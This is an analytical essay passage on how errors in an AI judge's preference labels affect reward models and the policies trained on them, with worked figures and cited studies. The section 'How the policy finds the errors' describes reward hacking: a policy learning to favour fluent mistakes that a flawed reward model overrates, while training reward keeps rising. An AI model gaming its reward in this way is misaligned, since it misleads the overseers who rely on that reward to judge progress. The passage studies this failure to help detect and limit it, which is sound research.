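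Suppose a judge is always wrong on 20% of pairs, perhaps those that depend on the direction of a movement, and right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%, the same as a judge that errs at random on 30% of pairs. In a rough model of learning, the reward model pools several labels on each kind of distinction and learns the majority label. The table gives the reward model's accuracy in per cent.

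| Labels pooled | Random errors only | Always wrong on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 78.7 |
| 11 | 92.2 | 79.9 |
| 21 | 97.4 | 80.0 |

A reward model that copies the second judge can reach at most 80%, even with more data. The two columns are similar up to about three labels, so either kind of judge could produce a rising curve at small scale. Ahn and colleagues' scores rose as they went from 10,000 to 40,000 pairs, which is compatible with either kind.

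The reward model's score gaps also become largest on the pairs it ranks wrongly. On the 80% of pairs that the judge usually gets right, some labels are still wrong, which limits the best-fitting gap to log 7, or about 1.95. On the other 20%, every label is wrong, so each further pass through the data widens the gap in favor of the worse answer.

A judge can do this damage even if it is sometimes right. In the earlier weightlifting example, the judge was right in 30% of disagreements about one kind of lift, but with enough data, the reward model would be right in none of them.

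Wu's experiments show how much the harm from label errors can depend on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps (clear pairs) or those with the smallest (close pairs). Errors on the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while errors on the close pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model's preference flipped on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. One would expect a judge to make most of its mistakes on close pairs, so tests with uniformly random swaps probably understate the harm. DPO is no safer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's accuracy dropped rapidly as the researchers flipped more labels in a way that depended on features such as answer length.

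### When the reward model knows better than the judge

The 80% ceiling assumes that the reward model copies the recurring errors, which requires it to distinguish the affected pairs from the others. If that is difficult, and the reward model has already learned the correct rule well in earlier training, the correct rule may be the easiest one to fit. Training on the 80% of pairs with mostly right labels would then generalize to the 20% with wrong ones.

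Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, because the usual experiment trains a stronger model on a weaker model's labels to see whether it outperforms the weaker one. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the premise is that the strong model already represents the task well and the weak labels only need to elicit that knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a theory of this for reward models, in which the strong network's prior knowledge affects what it needs from the weak one.

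In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used text reward models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to label training pairs for students with 8 billion, across two model families and six preference datasets. On new pairs from the same dataset, plain students scored a modest 1.2 points above their teachers on average, ranging from 3.1 points below to 4.9 above. The Llama students averaged 2.6 points above their teachers, while the Qwen students averaged 0.2 below.

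On datasets that neither model had trained on, the students did better than their teachers in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 2.4 points on average. Le and colleagues still call the transfer fragile, because the students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on correct labels. They estimate that weak labels caused only about 1.2 points of that gap and that the change of dataset caused most of it.

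Training on weak labels may pull the student towards quirks of one dataset and away from what it knew before. Adding a penalty for changes in the student's internal representations usually helped. When a Llama student was trained on one dataset and tested on another, the penalty raised its lead over its teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points. With the same penalty and datasets, a Qwen student scored 2.6 points below its teacher.

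VLM-RLAIF's reward model is unlikely to overcome its judge's errors in this way. It had at most about twice as many parameters as the judge, compared with five to eight times as many in these experiments. More importantly, the two models share a training recipe and a visual encoder, so the judge's recurring mistakes are among the easiest for the reward model to learn.

VideoDRM's gains suggest that training can bring out information that a video model does not use when judging. Labels with mostly random errors might also bring out some of this information. But VideoDRM's labels came from answer keys, and no one has published an experiment that tries this with a video model's own labels.

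### Why the judge's own labels make a misleading test

Developers normally set aside some labelled pairs to test the reward model. If the judge labelled those pairs too, the test measures agreement with the judge. For a reward model that is right with probability r and makes its mistakes independently of the judge, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

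If the judge is right 70% of the time (q = 0.70), a reward model that is right 80% of the time will match the judge's labels only 62% of the time: 56% when both are right and 6% when both are wrong. A developer who scores the reward model against those labels might conclude that it is worse than the judge, although it is ten points more accurate. Even a perfect reward model would score only 70%.

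A judge that is always wrong on the same 20% of pairs makes the test misleading, because a reward model that copies those errors agrees with the judge on all of those pairs and on 87.5% of the others.

| Reward model | True accuracy | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 70% |
| Makes its own independent errors | 80% | 62% |
| Copies the judge's recurring errors | 80% | 90% |

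Choosing the reward model that agrees most often with the judge's labels would favor one that copies the judge's errors over one that is never wrong. UnifiedReward may be a milder case, since it matched ChatGPT's labels far more often than GPT-4o did but scored no better than GPT-4o on VideoRewardBench.

Even when errors in the test labels are random, each extra point of a reward model's true accuracy adds only 2q − 1 points of agreement with the labels, where q is the fraction of labels that are correct. That is 0.4 points at q = 0.70 and 0.1 at q = 0.55. Noise in the test labels may also explain part of the flat accuracy in Wu's experiments. New annotators agreed with the original labels only 56% of the time, so those labels were a weak standard for telling good reward models from bad ones.

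### How the policy finds the errors

A reward model can look very accurate on ordinary pairs of answers and still train a policy to give wrong ones, because training favours the answers with the highest scores. Suppose 1 in 100 of the policy's answers is a fluent mistake that the reward model rates above every correct answer, and the reward model ranks all other answers correctly. It then ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly. But if a developer samples 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is a fluent mistake 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴).

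Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, even with the KL penalty. If the mistake scores 0.5 higher than everything else and β is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty makes the mistake 60% of the time, up from 1%. Researchers call this form of reward hacking over-optimisation.

Wu's results show how this can go unnoticed. Wu sampled up to 64 answers for each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers' scores rose with the number of samples for every reward model, even the one trained with 50% of its labels swapped. But the reward model trained on clean labels scored that model's choices no higher than random ones. A rising reward during training is therefore no evidence that a policy such as VLM-RLAIF's is improving, and VLM-RLAIF's reward could have risen even though its Video-MME result was flat.

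Training runs may stop long before they reach the best policy for a given reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect when training is limited in length. The dangerous errors are inflated scores for answers that the policy already gives fairly often. A self-judge is prone to these errors because the mistakes it is most likely to accept are the ones its own model usually makes.

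An overrated mistake can mislead the policy without scoring highest. If it scores above average and the policy gives it more often than the best answer, the policy may concentrate on the mistake first and stay there for a long time. The same can happen with a mediocre answer that is scored accurately. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy stalled on the mediocre answer, but when that answer also earned −1, the policy went straight to the best one. Underrating a mediocre answer can therefore help. VLM-RLAIF's "least wrong" labels instead steer the policy towards answers that are only partly right.

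### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models with reward models that they had stopped at different points in training. The best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness came from reward models of moderate accuracy. This evidence is limited because the study used one dataset and graded the policies with other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate. A policy could look worse just because its reward model had different faults from the grader's.

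In later experiments with larger models, Shang and colleagues also found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Ignoring errors on answers that score below the policy's average usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but still not a reliable one. These experiments also used another reward model as the ground truth.

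One explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a policy can learn very slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. Random label errors also shrink the gaps between scores. Rescaling the scores restores the gaps if they all shrink equally, but if they shrink mainly on difficult videos, the policy will learn mostly from the easy ones.

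*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts results depends on how developers use the model. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their accuracy closely tracked the quality of the chosen answers, with a correlation of 0.87. In PPO training with 17 reward models, those with low accuracy gave worse results, but all those scoring between about 50% and 68% gave similar results. Those scores are well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

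They also found that PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy descended from different models, even if the reward model scored well. This supports VLM-RLAIF's choice to build the reward model from the same family as the policy. It isn't a reason to take the labels from that family as well, because a developer could train a same-family reward model on an outside judge's labels.

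### Matching the remedy to the error

More labels are the cheapest remedy for a self-judge, but they work only against random errors.

When the order of the answers is random, position bias acts as random error. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves an equivalence of this kind for errors that favour one side. Judging each pair in both orders counters position bias but does little about misread videos. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If its two verdicts on a pair are independent, they agree on half of all pairs, and 90% of the agreed verdicts are right. From 40,000 pairs, the developer keeps 20,000 labels, which are as useful as 12,800 perfect ones. Judging each pair once would give the equivalent of 6,400. Judging 80,000 pairs once would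 also give 12,800 for the same number of verdicts, so swapping the order is most useful when videos or questions are scarce.

Calibrated confidence helps when the judge can distinguish hard pairs from easy ones. When a calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time, so training can give less weight to low-confidence judgments. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this on text maths with a 26-billion-parameter judge. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options, "correct" and "incorrect", and fitted two correction parameters to 1,024 labelled answers. They then used the resulting probabilities as rewards for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

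| Source of the reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Same base model, ordinary probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge matched the answer key, although its lead over the ordinary judge could be due to chance. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when it was trained with the answer key. Calibration reduces the weight of doubtful verdicts, but it can't correct the judge's confident mistakes. Both researchers work for the company that built the judge, and they ran each training setup only once. Their judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, whereas a model that judges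 itself has no size advantage.

Fixing recurring errors requires evidence that the judge does not already have, such as captions from another model or features from a better visual encoder. The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it raises the judge's accuracy from 0% to 60% on the fifth of pairs that the judge had been mislabeling. Most labels on those pairs would then be right, so the ceiling on the reward model's accuracy would rise from 80% to 100%. The reward model would still learn slowly from those pairs, because in a set of 40,000 pairs, the 8,000 affected ones would provide only as much information as 320 perfect labels. If the new evidence comes from a model that misreads the same videos, the ceiling would not change.

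Answer keys written by people don't depend on any model's reading of the video. Developers can also use them to find the types of question on which the judge falls below 50%, and discard its labels there. But a key can't be used to rank two wrong answers. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's training set, the untrained policy failed all eight attempts at 823 of 5,584 problems, so the answer key provided no training signal on those problems. They tried adding partial credit from the judge, based on how much of a solution came before its first error. On the hard problems, this produced 75.7%, compared with 75.3% for the key alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
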